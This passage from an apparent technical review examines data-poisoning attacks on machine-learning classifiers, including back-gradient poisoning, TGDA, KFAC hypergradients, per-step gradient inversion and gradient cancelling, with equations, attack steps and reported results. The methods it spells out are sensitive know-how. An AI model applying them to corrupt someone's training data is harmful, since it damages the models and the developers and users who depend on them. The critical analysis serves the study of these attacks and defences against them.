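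The reversal is perfect in exact arithmetic, but Maclaurin and colleagues write that it "fails utterly" on a computer. Each forward step multiplies the velocity by γ and rounds off its last digits, and each backward step divides by γ, which magnifies the rounding error. At γ = 0.9, a hundred backward steps multiply an error by almost 38,000. They fixed this by storing only the digits that each multiplication discards, which take less than one bit per number on average. At γ = 0.9, the method needs about 200 times less memory than storing the whole history.

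Muñoz-González and colleagues applied the idea to plain gradient descent, which has no velocity. They wrote that a fixed step size makes it possible to trace training backwards exactly. But the forward step is w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇_wF(w_t, x), and undoing it requires the gradient at w_t, which is the point the attacker is trying to find. The algorithm printed in the 2017 paper uses the gradient at the later point instead:

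w_t ≈ w_{t+1} + η∇_wF(w_{t+1}, x)

The one-parameter model shows how far off this is. Each forward step halves the distance between w and the optimum, so a true reverse step has to double it. The printed rule gives 1.5w − 0.05z, which multiplies the distance by only 1.5. With z = 1 and three training steps from w = 0:

| | True reversal | Printed rule |
|---|---|---|
| After training | 0.0875 | 0.0875 |
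| One step back | 0.0750 | 0.0813 |
| Two steps back | 0.0500 | 0.0719 |
| Three steps back | 0 | 0.0578 |

The error is much smaller when the learning rate is low compared with the curvature. If a forward step shrinks the distance by 1%, the true reverse factor is 1.0101 and the printed rule uses 1.01. Over 100 steps back, these compound to 2.73 and 2.70.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, call gradient descent without momentum non-reversible, which is slightly too strong mathematically. In the example, the earlier point is w_t = 2w_{t+1} − 0.1z, and for any smooth loss with a small enough learning rate there is exactly one earlier point. For a neural network, though, finding it requires solving an equation at every step, and precision runs out again. In the example, 60 training steps shrink the distance to the optimum by a factor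 of about 10¹⁸, but standard double-precision numbers hold only about 16 digits, so the starting point can no longer be recovered from w.

The faulty reversal may have weakened the 2017 attack, but it is unclear by how much. It has no effect on the hypergradient in the example, because H and M are constant there and the result is correct even along the wrong path. For logistic regression and neural networks, H and M vary with w, so the wrong path can give a wrong hypergradient. The printed algorithm also evaluates them one step too late throughout, at w_T to w_1, whereas the chain rule and Domke's version use w_{T−1} to w_0. Muñoz-González and colleagues did not compare their hypergradients with exact ones. A bad gradient would weaken the attack, but it would not inflate the damage they reported, because they measured that damage by training on the poisoned data.

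There was also little need to save memory by recomputing the training history. Logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 parameters, so a history of 60 steps fits in about two megabytes. Even for the network with 450,000 parameters, 200 steps would need 360 megabytes. The 2017 paper credits both Domke and Maclaurin and colleagues with recomputing the history, but Domke's method stored it, as *Implicit differentiation for fast hyperparameter selection in non-smooth convex learning* (2021) points out.

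### Tests on spam, ransomware and digits

Muñoz-González and colleagues tried the attack on two security datasets and on MNIST. All the training sets were small.

| Task | Model | Clean examples | Poisoned, at most | Effect on test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Two linear classifiers | 100 | 20 | rose to about 30% |
| Spam | Network with 10 hidden neurons | 100 | 20 | rose to about 25% |
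| Ten digits | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 60 | almost doubled |
| 8s read as 3s | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 40 | on 8s, from about 20% to 50% |
| Digits 1, 5 and 6 | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 | from 2% to 4.3% |
| Digits 1, 5 and 6 | Convolutional network | 1,000 | 10 | no significant change |

The spam test used the Spambase emails, with 54 features that record whether a given word is present. The ransomware data had 530 samples of ransomware, which encrypts a user's files and demands payment, and 549 harmless programs, with 400 yes-or-no features such as whether the program changes the file system. The linear classifiers were logistic regression and Adaline, an early model that minimizes squared error. In each of 10 random splits, the attacker had 100 examples for training and 400 for validation, and the rest were used for testing. The attacker knew the victim's training set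 exactly. T was 200 for the network, 100 for logistic regression and 80 for Adaline.

On spam, the linear classifiers reached an error of about 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training set, a poisoning ratio of about 0.18. Since 39% of the emails are spam, letting everything through would give an error of 39%, so the poisoned classifiers were not much better than having no filter. The small network was somewhat more robust. On ransomware the results were similar, except that the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models.

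These are large effects, but 100 emails is a tiny training set, and for the reasons given in the previous sections, the same proportion of poison would probably do less damage to a larger one. It's also unclear whether the poisoned examples could be real emails. An email either contains a word or it doesn't, but gradient ascent changes features by fractions, and the paper describes limiting the feature values but not rounding them to 0 or 1.

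Experiments on the same datasets tested transfer, where the attacker crafts the poison against one type of model and the victim trains another. Poison made for either linear classifier hurt the other about as much. It hurt the network less, but still noticeably. Poison made for the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. The attacker had the victim's training data in all these tests, so they show what happens when only the type of model is unknown. An attacker who also had to collect substitute data would presumably do worse.

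For the ten-digit test, Muñoz-González and colleagues used 1,000 validation and 8,000 test images in each of 10 splits, with T = 60. They started from copies of random training images with random new labels. The resulting poison did far more damage than the same number of random label flips. The damage affected all ten digits, though some, such as 5, were easier to poison.

The test with 8s and 3s was error-specific. The attacker's validation set held only 8s, relabelled as 3s, and the attacker tried to lower the loss on them, so the algorithm ran as before with the sign of the objective reversed. Forty poisoned images, under 4% of the training set, made the model misread about half of all 8s, mostly as 3s. Errors on 3s also rose slightly. Since roughly one image in ten is an 8, a 30-point rise in the error rate on 8s lowers overall accuracy by only about 3 points.

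### The convolutional network

Although the paper's title refers to poisoning deep learning algorithms, only its last experiment attacks a deep network. Earlier work had poisoned a network by freezing all but its final layer and attacking that layer as a logistic classifier. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead differentiated through the training of every layer of a convolutional network, a type of model that detects small patterns across an image. To limit the computation, they kept only the digits 1, 5 and 6 and added 10 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones. They made two passes over the 10 images and repeated the experiment on five splits of the data.

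The network's error rose slightly but not significantly. Random label flips had no substantial effect on it either. Ten images crafted in the same way for logistic regression more than doubled that model's error, so that amount of poison was enough to harm at least one model.

The experiment can't show whether the network resists poisoning or the attack on it was weak. The network may resist because it is flexible enough to fit a few odd examples without changing its predictions elsewhere. But the poisoned images suggest a weak attack. Those made for logistic regression were visibly altered, while those made for the network were indistinguishable from the originals. Muñoz-González and colleagues compared the network's images to adversarial test examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that fool a trained model. But adversarial test examples cause errors, and these images caused hardly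 any, so they may look unchanged because the search made little progress. Images made for logistic regression had no effect on the network, and images made for the network affected logistic regression about as much as random flips.

The 2017 experiments by Muñoz-González and colleagues support the claim that an attacker can differentiate through the whole training of a deep network, and that the resulting attack does serious damage to small models. Their conclusion is broader, stating that "neural networks can be significantly compromised" by an attacker who controls a small fraction of the training data. The evidence for this comes from the network with 10 hidden neurons, which has fewer than 600 parameters in its spam version and learned from 100 emails. It doesn't extend to the convolutional network, the only deep one they tested. They named the lack of extensive tests on deep networks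 as the main limitation and noted that such networks seemed more resilient.

### Reverse-mode hypergradients since 2017

Some of the same researchers kept using the method on small models. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) computes hypergradients for the poisoned points and the regularization settings in the same backward pass. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, January 2026) applies the method to regression, where a model predicts a number rather than a category. The researchers poisoned linear models and networks with two hidden layers, using data on loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use. The attacker could change the target values as well as the inputs, and controlled up to 45% of the training set. The algorithm takes the second derivatives at the earlier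 point of each step, as the chain rule requires. Existing defences often protected poorly against poisoned data that resembled clean data, and sometimes made the model perform worse than it did with no defence.

Engstrom and colleagues brought the method to large networks in 2025. They call the hypergradient a "metagradient" and compute it exactly with an algorithm named REPLAY, which reruns training forwards from saved checkpoints instead of reversing it. The rerun passes through the same parameters as the original run if the order of the data and every other random choice are fixed. REPLAY saves a few checkpoints, reruns training from the last one to recover the final stretch, works backwards through that stretch, deletes it and moves to the one before. Applying this recursively saves memory but takes more computing time. A run of 1,024 steps, divided into 32 stretches, needs about 64 stored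 states and about as much computation as three training runs, plus the backward pass.

Domke had already suggested checkpointing with logarithmic storage in 2012, and Maclaurin and colleagues had dismissed checkpointing as needing too much memory for large networks.

Engstrom and colleagues found that, for standard training procedures, even exact metagradients were often infinite and generally useless for optimization, because the final model doesn't vary smoothly enough with the data. They had to make training smoother, for instance by scaling down the network's output and by replacing max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of an image, with averaging. These changes barely reduced accuracy. The same lack of smoothness might also have limited the 2017 attack on the convolutional network, though this is a guess.

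With both changes in place, the attack worked on a deep network. Engstrom and colleagues let the attacker alter the pixels and labels of 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%), while keeping every pixel in the valid range. Test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%. Under the same limits, gradient cancelling, covered in a later section, lowered accuracy by less than one point. An attacker can't make the victim choose a smooth training procedure, so the researchers also trained a standard version of the network on the same poisoned images. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

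That is strong evidence against reading the 2017 result as a sign that deep networks are safe from this kind of attack. The two experiments can't be compared directly, because the later one used 100 times as many poisoned images, adjustable labels and a harder dataset. But poisoning 2.5% of the training data lowered accuracy by 10 points, which shows that the hypergradient can be used to find damaging data for a deep network when it is calculated exactly and training is smooth.

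Much recent work uses these gradients to understand or improve training data. If each training example has a weight in the loss, normally 1, the derivative of a model's output with respect to that weight predicts how the output would change if the example were removed. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom used REPLAY to compute this derivative exactly for all training examples at once. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on their method and describes its predictions about removed data as nearly perfect. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) follows the gradients to learn which examples should get more weight, and *GUILD* (2026) uses them to guide the collection of new demonstrations for systems that learn by imitation.

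Smoothness is still necessary. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that whether such attributions are valid depends on the training recipe. It also fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of its data, so only the data weights can change the result. A poisoning attacker usually cannot control these in the victim's training run, and has to hope that poison crafted for one run also harms another.

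## Two other attacks on neural networks: a poison-generating network and inverted gradients

The back-gradient attack of 2017 adjusts one poisoned example at a time. This is manageable for ten images but very slow for the thousand or more that make up even 3% of a full-size dataset. In 2022, Lu and colleagues proposed total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), which trains a second neural network to produce all the poisoned examples together. They also ran the back-gradient attack on the full MNIST training set, so the two can be compared directly. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) moved further from the usual setting in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, where the attacker makes new poison at every step of the victim's training.

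### The attacker as leader

TGDA solves the leader-follower game that Lu and colleagues see in poisoning. The attacker chooses the poisoned data x to raise the validation loss ℓ, the victim chooses the parameters w to lower the training loss f(x, w), and the two take small steps in turn:

x_new = x + η₁ Dℓ

w_new = w − η₂ ∇_w f(x, w)

The victim's step is ordinary gradient descent. The attacker's step follows the total derivative Dℓ, which covers both ways that x could affect ℓ. If H is again the Hessian of the training loss and M holds its mixed second derivatives,

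Dℓ = ∇_x ℓ − Mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_w ℓ

The first term, the direct effect, is zero because the validation set contains no poison. The second has the same form as the implicit hypergradient used against linear classifiers. TGDA computes it with conjugate gradients at the current w, without waiting for training to converge, so the result is approximate. Conjugate gradients are also guaranteed to converge only if the loss surface has no downward curvature, but a neural network's loss surface often has some.

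An attacker can avoid second derivatives by maximizing the same loss that training minimizes, measured on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. This zero-sum version is much easier to solve, but the attacker can raise the loss by making the poison hard to fit, which need not harm the model on clean images. In tests at a poisoning ratio of 0.03, the zero-sum version lowered logistic regression's accuracy on MNIST by only 0.02 points and slightly raised the accuracy of two neural networks.

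### Back-gradient poisoning as a k-step version of the same game

Lu and colleagues interpret back-gradient poisoning as k-step unrolled gradient descent ascent, where k is the number of training steps that the attacker differentiates through. When k = 1, the hypergradient is −ηMᵀ∇_wℓ. It has no Hessian term, so the attacker ignores how strongly the other data limit changes to the weights. TGDA corresponds to letting k go to infinity.

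*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (March 2026) derives this limit assuming that the simulated training starts at the optimum. From other starting points, the two calculations can give different directions, so TGDA is not necessarily the more accurate method for a half-trained network.

The reading also omits a difference in how the attacks treat the attacker's copy of the model. In the game, the copy keeps its parameters from one attacker move to the next, while the 2017 attack retrains it from w₀ after every adjustment. Lu and colleagues tried something similar with TGDA by resetting the copy to its clean, pretrained parameters each time. With the reset, the accuracy drop shrank from 1.50 to 1.27 points for a three-layer network and from 1.11 to 0.80 for a convolutional one.

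### One network that makes all the poison

Most of the work in computing Dℓ goes into finding the vector v = H⁻¹∇_wℓ, which depends on the model and the data as a whole and so is the same for every poisoned example. An attacker who moves all the examples together finds v once per move and multiplies it by each example's own Mᵀ, while an attacker who moves them one by one has to find v again for each. The 2017 attack moves one example at a time, but it could have used the same shortcut, because the vector it carries back through training does not depend on which example the attacker wants to adjust.

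Another difference in TGDA is that the attacker adjusts the parameters θ of a generator network, which takes clean training images and returns altered ones, instead of adjusting pixels directly. Adjusting pixels would mean optimizing 987,840 values for the 1,260 images that the MNIST attack adds at a ratio of 0.03. Applying the chain rule once more turns the derivative for the pixels into a derivative for θ. The number of values to optimize then doesn't grow with the amount of poison, and according to Lu and colleagues, neither does the running time.

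For MNIST, the generator has three fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10, it is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The generator receives each image with its label and changes only the image, so TGDA is a clean-label attack, whereas the back-gradient attack starts from mislabelled copies.

Before the attack begins, the generator is trained to reproduce its input, so its first poisoned images look like real ones. The attacker's objective does not require later images to stay realistic. Pretraining also made the attack more damaging. Without it, accuracy fell by 0.26 points instead of 2.79 for logistic regression, and by 0.41 instead of 1.11 for the convolutional network.

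By default, the victim's copy takes 20 training steps for every generator step. If the copy never trains on the poison, the attack has almost no effect. Reversing the ratio to 20 generator steps per training step lowered the three-layer network's accuracy slightly more (1.71 points instead of 1.50) but took ten times as much computation.

### Results with 3% poison

Lu and colleagues compared the attacks on the full MNIST training set at a poisoning ratio of 0.03. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points and the time needed to craft the poison. Their label flips are the baseline.

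| MNIST model | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Back-gradient | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 (27 hours) | 2.79 (1.1 hours) |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 (239 hours) | 1.50 (15 hours) |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 (2,153 hours) | 1.11 (75 hours) |

Back-gradient poisoning still works on logistic regression, but its effect is smaller than in 2017. It raised the error by about a third, from 7.65% to 10.18%. The original experiment almost doubled the error, but it used twice the proportion of poison and only 1,000 clean images. The attack on the convolutional network took 90 days of computing and added nine mistakes in 10,000 test images, a difference that could easily be chance. This supports the earlier suspicion that the 2017 attack has little effect on deep networks.

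TGDA was 16 to 29 times faster and did more damage to every model. On the convolutional network, it raised the error from 0.87% to 1.98%, with nearly identical results across three runs.

The comparison can't show that TGDA's derivative is better than one obtained by unrolling. Lu and colleagues ran the published back-gradient code unchanged because it generates poisoned points one at a time and didn't fit their framework. So the two attacks differ in how they compute the derivative, whether they move examples together, whether they use a generator, and how they label the examples. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap in results.

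Lu and colleagues judged that back-gradient poisoning required too much computation to run on CIFAR-10. TGDA lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network by 4.29 points, from 69.44% to 65.15%. It lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, by 5.54 points, from 94.95% to 89.41%, which more than doubled the error. The ResNet attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors, each working on an eighth of the data.

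MetaPoison was the closest to an unrolling attack in the CIFAR-10 tests. It computes the effect of the poison two training steps ahead and averages over 24 copies of the model. It lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 2.05 points, but it was built to cause errors on a chosen image, so this is weak evidence about how much unrolling could reduce overall accuracy with an objective designed for that.

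The poison sometimes also worked on models other than the one it was made for. Images crafted against logistic regression lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by only 0.12 points. Images crafted against the convolutional network lowered accuracy by 1.47 points on the three-layer network and 3.22 points on logistic regression. Poison made for logistic regression lowered that model's accuracy by less, 2.79 points, so TGDA did not find the best attack even on the simplest model.

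### Who moves first

The game can also run with the victim as leader. The victim then chooses parameters while anticipating how the attacker will respond, and the attacker takes ordinary steps. Lu and colleagues found that this order weakened the attack on every MNIST model:

| Model | Attacker leads | Victim leads |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 | 1.06 |
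| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 0.47 |

They concluded that a model is more robust if its developer acts one step ahead of the attacker, even without any other defence. But in their standard test, a new model trains on the finished poison in the ordinary way, whichever side led while the attacker was crafting it. If they used that test here, the smaller drops in accuracy show that an attacker who ignores retraining makes weaker poison, and give little evidence about how a developer could protect a model. The attacker usually leads, because the attacker has to release the data before the victim trains.

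TGDA became the main baseline for gradient cancelling. By 2023, Lu and colleagues described existing indiscriminate attacks as relatively ineffective against modern architectures.

### Replacing the Hessian with a cheaper approximation

TGDA's expensive part is the product H⁻¹∇_wℓ, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* replaces only that part. KFAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, treats each layer of the network separately and describes its curvature with two small matrices. Matrix A records how the layer's inputs vary together, and matrix B does the same for the gradients at its outputs. If V is the part of the vector that belongs to the layer, arranged in the shape of the layer's weights, the product with the inverse Hessian becomes

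B⁻¹ V A⁻¹

A layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs has 78,400 weights, so its full block of the Hessian has over 6 billion entries. A and B together have about 625,000. The attacker can invert them directly instead of using conjugate gradients, which would need many passes over the data.

KFAC achieves this saving through several approximations. It ignores interactions between layers, drops the part of the Hessian that can introduce negative curvature, and replaces an average of products with a product of averages. It also needs a small constant added to A and B so that they can be inverted.

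The researchers reran TGDA at a ratio of 0.03 with each method, averaging over five runs:

| Model and data | Drop with conjugate gradients | Drop with KFAC | Hours, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.78 | 5.40 | 0.7 and 0.4 |
| Multilayer network, MNIST | 1.48 | 3.99 | 7.3 and 3.2 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.04 | 3.44 | 21.5 and 6.2 |

TGDA also only approximates the inverse, which may explain why a cruder description of the curvature leads to a better attack. An attacker has to stop conjugate gradients after a limited number of iterations, and the intermediate answer can be poor when the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. In a linear regression with 500 parameters and 100 data points, ten iterations left an error of 7.8% in the inverse, compared with 0.8% for KFAC. That test favours KFAC, which in theory matches the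 Hessian exactly for linear regression, but it shows how inaccurate a truncated calculation can be.

On MNIST, the conjugate-gradient results match those from 2022 almost exactly, so KFAC's gain there looks real. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. TGDA lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 4.29 points in 2022 but by only 2.04 in the 2026 experiment. KFAC increased the drop to 3.44 points, which is still smaller than in 2022. The setups differ in several ways. In 2026 the generator started from random noise instead of training images, and the clean network was less accurate, at 64.30%.

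Much of the time can also be saved without calculating curvature. BOME, a method that uses only first derivatives, was about as fast as KFAC and caused drops of 2.22, 1.63 and 2.15 points on the three tasks. The researchers did not rerun the attack on ResNet-18 or compare KFAC with back-gradient poisoning.

The logistic regression result may be the most informative. The model is small and its training problem is convex, yet a better calculation of the same derivative nearly doubled the drop in accuracy. The drops reported in 2022 were therefore well below what an attacker with the same access could achieve.

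### Building data that reproduce a harmful gradient

Bouaziz and colleagues started from attacks on distributed training, in which many machines compute gradients and send them to a central server. A malicious machine can send any list of numbers in place of its gradient, and researchers had shown that this can ruin a neural network. An attacker who can supply only data has less freedom, because the victim computes the gradient. The network in the paper's main experiments has 1.6 million parameters, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so most lists of 1.6 million numbers are not the gradient of any image.

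They asked whether an attacker can nevertheless find images whose gradients come close to a harmful one. At each training step, their attacker does the following:

1. Take the victim's current parameters and compute gradients on a separate set of clean images, to estimate the gradient of the victim's next batch.
2. Use this estimate to work out a harmful target gradient.
3. Adjust the poisoned images by gradient descent until their average gradient is as close as possible to the target, clipping the pixels to the permitted range after each adjustment.
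4. Add the images to the victim's next batch.

The third stage is gradient inversion, a technique from privacy research. An eavesdropper there reconstructs training images from the gradients they produced, so images that match those gradients must exist. A harmful gradient did not come from any image, so the search may find no image whose gradient is close to it.

The one-parameter model shows the attacker's goal. Let the loss on a data point z be ½(w − z)², and let w be 1. The next batch has 99 clean points at 0 and one poisoned point. Each clean point has a gradient of 1 and the poisoned point has a gradient of 1 − z, so the average is 1 − z/100. The attacker needs z = 200 to make the average −1, which would move w away from the clean points as fast as clean data would move it toward them. If points must stay between −6 and 6, the best choice is z = 6, which gives an average of 0.94 and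 only slows training by 6%.

The example also shows why acting at every step helps the attacker. A permanent point at 200 would stop increasing w once w reached 2, the average of the batch. An attacker who can replace the point at each step sets z to 200w, which makes w grow without limit. If z had to stay within ±6, replacing the point would achieve no more than leaving it fixed. The attacker can do more against a neural network, because the gradient of a valid image depends on the network's weights and can grow as they do.

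Bouaziz and colleagues tried three target gradients. Gradient ascent tries to make the batch's average gradient point in the opposite direction to the clean one, so that training undoes itself. The orthogonal attack tries to turn the average by 90 degrees, so that training stalls. "Little is Enough", which other researchers designed to slip past defences in distributed training, uses the target

g − cσ

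where g is the average clean gradient and σ lists how much each of its entries varies between clean examples. The attacker chooses the multiplier c that shifts the victim's combined gradient the furthest.

### Which images the attacker may use

The main experiments allow any poisoned image of the right size with valid pixel values (0 to 255) and any of the ten labels. The images don't have to look like anything, and a person checking the data could probably spot them. Bouaziz and colleagues also tested a looser rule, with no limit on pixel values, and a stricter one that required each poisoned image to be very close to a real image. The attack weakened as the rule became stricter.

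The victim trained the network for 50 epochs (passes through the clean data). The researchers ran each setting four times, with different starting parameters and data splits. The amount of poison, λ, is the poisoned share of each batch rather than of a fixed dataset.

With plain gradient descent and 1% poison, "Little is Enough" made training diverge in three of the four runs, leaving the network at about 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes. The claim that 1% of poison can reduce a network to random performance is based on these runs. The other two targets only slowed training slightly at that share. To reverse a batch's average gradient with 1% of the data, the poison needs a gradient 99 times as large as the clean one, which valid images may be unable to produce. All three attacks brought the network down to 10% at the same share when the attacker could send gradients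 directly, so restricting the attacker to images does make the attacks less effective.

Other training choices gave the victim considerable protection:

- Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, rescales each update, so that one huge gradient can't throw the network off course. No data attack made the convolutional network collapse under Adam. At a share of 1%, its best validation accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3% under "Little is Enough". At 20% it fell to 62.1% and took 22 epochs to reach, up from 4.
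- MultiKrum, a defence that averages only gradients that lie close to one another, blocked nearly all the gradient-ascent poison at low shares. It let through more than 90% of the "Little is Enough" poison, which sharply lowered accuracy at a share of 5%.
- Early stopping, in which the developer keeps the version of the model that did best on validation data, also limited the damage.

A small vision transformer, a newer type of image network, was harder to attack. The gradient-ascent and orthogonal attacks could still make it collapse when it was trained with Adam, but only with a larger share of poisoned data.

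### Is the 1% result comparable with the others?

The attacker in these experiments knows the victim's exact parameters at every step, its update rule and how it combines gradients. The attacker cannot see the clean images in the next batch, but has other images from the same source. Most importantly, the attacker can add new poison to every batch until training ends. Bouaziz and colleagues chose these conditions to compare attacks through data and attacks through gradients on equal terms, and they call this threat model impractical for now.

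The result is therefore not comparable with those of back-gradient poisoning or TGDA, where the attacker supplies a finished dataset and has no further influence. That poison has to work without the attacker knowing the model's starting parameters or the order of the training data, whereas poison made by gradient inversion only has to work once, on parameters the attacker can see. The experiments don't test whether the accumulated images would harm a new model trained on them.

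The percentages also measure different things. With a fixed dataset that is 1% poison, the model trains on the same few poisoned images in every epoch. If the gradient-inversion attacker kept going for all 50 epochs, the victim would receive about half as many different poisoned images as there are clean ones. A run that diverges early needs far fewer, but the attacker still chooses each one in response to what the model has just learned.

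Gradient inversion shows that limiting an attacker to valid images and a small share of each batch is not enough to protect a network trained by plain gradient descent. Attacks with fixed data cause much smaller drops in accuracy. This must be partly because it is hard to choose all the poison in advance, and partly because the methods researchers have used to choose it are weak.

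## Gradient cancelling: choosing a damaged model and building data that trains to it

Gradient inversion needs new poison at every training step because the harmful gradient changes with the victim's parameters. An attacker who fixes the parameters in advance has only one gradient to match and can finish the poison before the victim starts training. In 2023, Lu and colleagues used this idea in an attack called Gradient Canceling. The attacker first chooses a damaged model, called the target parameters, then adjusts the poisoned examples until the clean and poisoned data together give a training gradient of zero at the target. Gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero, so a victim whose training reaches the target will stay there.

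Back-gradient poisoning and TGDA both require calculating how a change in the poison would change the trained model. Gradient cancelling skips that calculation and never trains the victim's model while crafting the poison, but the attacker has to pick a good target model without being certain that training will produce it.

### The objective and the update

Let w be the target parameters, which stay fixed throughout the attack. Let g(μ) be the average gradient of the loss over the clean training data at w, and g(ν) the average over the poisoned data. The gradient on the mixture is (1 − λ)g(μ) + λg(ν). Dividing by 1 − λ gives g(μ) + ε_d g(ν), and the attacker minimizes half its squared length:

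minimize over the poisoned data: ½‖g(μ) + ε_d g(ν)‖²

The minimum possible value is zero, reached when the two gradients cancel exactly. At a poisoning ratio of 0.03, the poisoned examples' average gradient must then be about 33 times as long as the clean average and point the opposite way.

The attack has five stages:

1. Copy a random sample of clean training examples to serve as the first version of the poison.
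2. Compute g(μ). This needs doing only once, because neither the clean data nor w will change.
3. Compute g(ν) and the gradient that remains, r = g(μ) + ε_d g(ν).
4. Move each poisoned example z_j to z_j − (η/n) M_jᵀ r. Here η is the step size, n is the number of clean examples, and M_j holds the mixed second derivatives of the loss on z_j.
5. Project the examples back onto the permitted set, which for images means clipping every pixel to the valid range. Return to stage 3.

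Computing the product M_jᵀ r takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient, and the attacker already has r, so the attack needs neither an inverse Hessian nor a backward pass through training.

The attacker could adjust labels as well as inputs, but Lu and colleagues changed only the inputs. Their poison therefore starts as correctly labelled images, and they call the attack clean-label.

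If the attacker could choose any distribution of poisoned data, the objective would be convex, because the average gradient is linear in the distribution. Lu and colleagues outline a method for this case that adds one point at a time and adjusts the weights of the others. But an attacker has to supply a finite set of examples, so in their experiments they moved a fixed number of equally weighted points. That problem is generally not convex, so the search can get stuck.

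### A one-parameter example

The model from the back-gradient section illustrates the attack. Nine clean points at zero give a loss of 4.5w², and one poisoned point z adds ½(w − z)². Training on the clean points alone would end at w = 0, but the attacker wants training to end at w = 1.

At w = 1, the clean gradient is 9 and the poisoned point's gradient is 1 − z. They add up to 10 − z, so z = 10 cancels them. The attacker could also find this value step by step. With summed losses, the objective is ½(10 − z)², and a step size of 0.5 halves the remaining gradient each time:

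| Step | z | Remaining gradient at w = 1 | Where training would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The victim then trains on all ten points, which the attacker never had to simulate. With z = 10 and a learning rate of 0.05, each training step gives w_new = 0.5w + 0.5, so w goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and on towards 1.

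Suppose valid points must lie between −6 and 6. The best choice is then z = 6, which leaves a gradient of 4 at the target, and training ends at 0.6, part of the way there. Adding poisoned points makes the target easier to reach. With nine of them, each needs to be only at 2, well inside the permitted range. Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they attacked a linear regression on two-dimensional data. They reached the target at every poisoning ratio they tried, and the poisoned points lay closer to the clean data as the ratio grew.

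### The KKT attack

Gradient cancelling refines an attack on linear classifiers that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) introduced in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They wanted poison that would get past filters that discard unusual examples before training. Their KKT attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which a solution to an optimization problem must satisfy. For a model trained without constraints, these conditions require only that the gradient be zero.

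Koh and colleagues called the target "decoy parameters". They found candidates by adding label-flipped test examples to the clean data and training on the result, varying which examples they flipped and how many copies they added. A good decoy has a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data. If its clean loss is high, other parameters will probably fit the combined clean and poisoned data better, and training will find those instead.

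They also proved that two distinct points are enough for two-class SVMs and logistic regression if the permitted region for each class is convex. If some set of poisoned points produces a given model, copies of one point per class can produce it too, using no more poison in total. The attacker then has to find only two positions and the number of copies of each. For an SVM with a fixed split between the classes, this search is a convex problem that standard software can solve.

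With a poisoning ratio of 0.03, the KKT attack raised an SVM's error on the Enron emails from 2.9% to 22.5%, even against the most effective of five filters. An attack using the implicit hypergradient raised it to 18.3%. The KKT attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds on two processor cores, while the hypergradient attack took 286 minutes and also used a graphics processor. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews that was too large for the hypergradient attack, the KKT attack raised the error from 11.9% to 27.8%.

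Koh and colleagues let the attacker use the test set to build the decoys, so these figures probably overstate what an attacker without that access could do. The method was also hard to extend because it relied on a convex search for the poisoned points and tried every split between the classes, which becomes impractical when there are many classes.

They also found that the attack did not have to reach its decoy to succeed. Aiming at a very inaccurate decoy that it could not reach sometimes did more damage than exactly reaching a less inaccurate one, which matters for the later work on neural networks.

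### Adding one point at a time

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, kept the target model but replaced the search for a cancelling set. Their attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poison so far, then finds the permitted point where this model's loss exceeds the target's by the most. The attacker adds that point, which penalizes the current model more than the target, then retrains and repeats.

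For convex losses with suitable regularization, they proved that the trained model approaches any target that training on some data could produce. They measured the distance to the target as the largest amount by which the trained model's loss on any single point exceeds the target's. After T added points, the bound on that distance is

(α(T) + clean loss of the target − clean loss of the clean model) / (γT)

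Here α(T) grows logarithmically with T, and γ is a constant for a given target and task. The bound shrinks as the attacker adds points and is smaller for targets that fit the clean data well.

Suya and colleagues tested this second implication on an SVM that tells 1s from 7s. They built two targets with almost the same accuracy, 88.8% and 88.9%, but with clean losses of 4,941 and 3,233. Getting equally close to each target took 5,810 poisoned points for the first and 2,432 for the second. An attacker who looks only at accuracy may therefore choose a target that requires far more poisoned points than necessary.

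On SVMs, their attack lowered accuracy about as much as the KKT attack. On logistic regression, it lowered accuracy far more, because the KKT search is no longer convex. With 181 poisoned points on the dog and fish images, their attack lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 72.5%, whereas accuracy was 99.5% with the KKT attack.

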